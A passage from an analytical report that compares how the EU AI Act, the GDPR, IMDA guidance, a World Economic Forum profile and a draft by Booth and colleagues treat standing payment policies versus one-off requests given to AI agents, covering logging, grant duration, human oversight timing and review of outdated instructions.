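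A profile authorises a deployment, so it can't replace a record of each payment. Each record can cite the profile to identify the grant and the policy version, provided the firm keeps old versions. The World Economic Forum expects profiles to develop into a format that software can read and enforce. Until then, someone would have to make sure the profile and the payment software contain the same limits.

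### Where the texts treat standing policies differently

| Text | Binding? | Duration and retained state | Difference between standing policies and requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs for at least six months; no limit on how long a grant lasts | None |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 7 | Yes, now | Personal data only as long as the purpose needs it; people can withdraw consent | None |
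| Booth and colleagues | No, a draft with questions | Asks about revoking keys and changing permissions | Includes action "in response to an input", but asks nothing separate about it |
| IMDA | No, guidance | Logs of actions and decisions | Its levels of human involvement don't depend on when someone gave the instruction |
| World Economic Forum | No, a voluntary profile | Regular reviews, time-limited access and a description of memory | Treats workflows with fixed steps as automation, outside the profile |

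The World Economic Forum's distinction differs slightly from the one between a request and a standing policy. The firm might conclude that an assistant with a fixed matching rule needs no profile, even if the assistant could keep paying under an outdated policy for years. An agent that clears the March invoices at the owner's request would need one, although its authority ends on Friday.

Human oversight also depends on timing. Being able to stop a system does little good if a policy runs overnight and nobody gets a warning, and Article 14 doesn't address this problem. Such a run could probably comply, because the article doesn't require a person to approve each action. The deployer would still need to work out who receives the warning and whether that person can act before the payment goes through.

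The two binding texts don't require anyone to confirm that an old instruction still reflects what the principal wants. The GDPR comes closest, because a firm that no longer has a valid purpose for using personal data must stop using it. But that rule protects the people described in the data. If the owner has merely forgotten her policy, and the suppliers' details are still necessary for paying them, the GDPR doesn't prompt her to review the policy.
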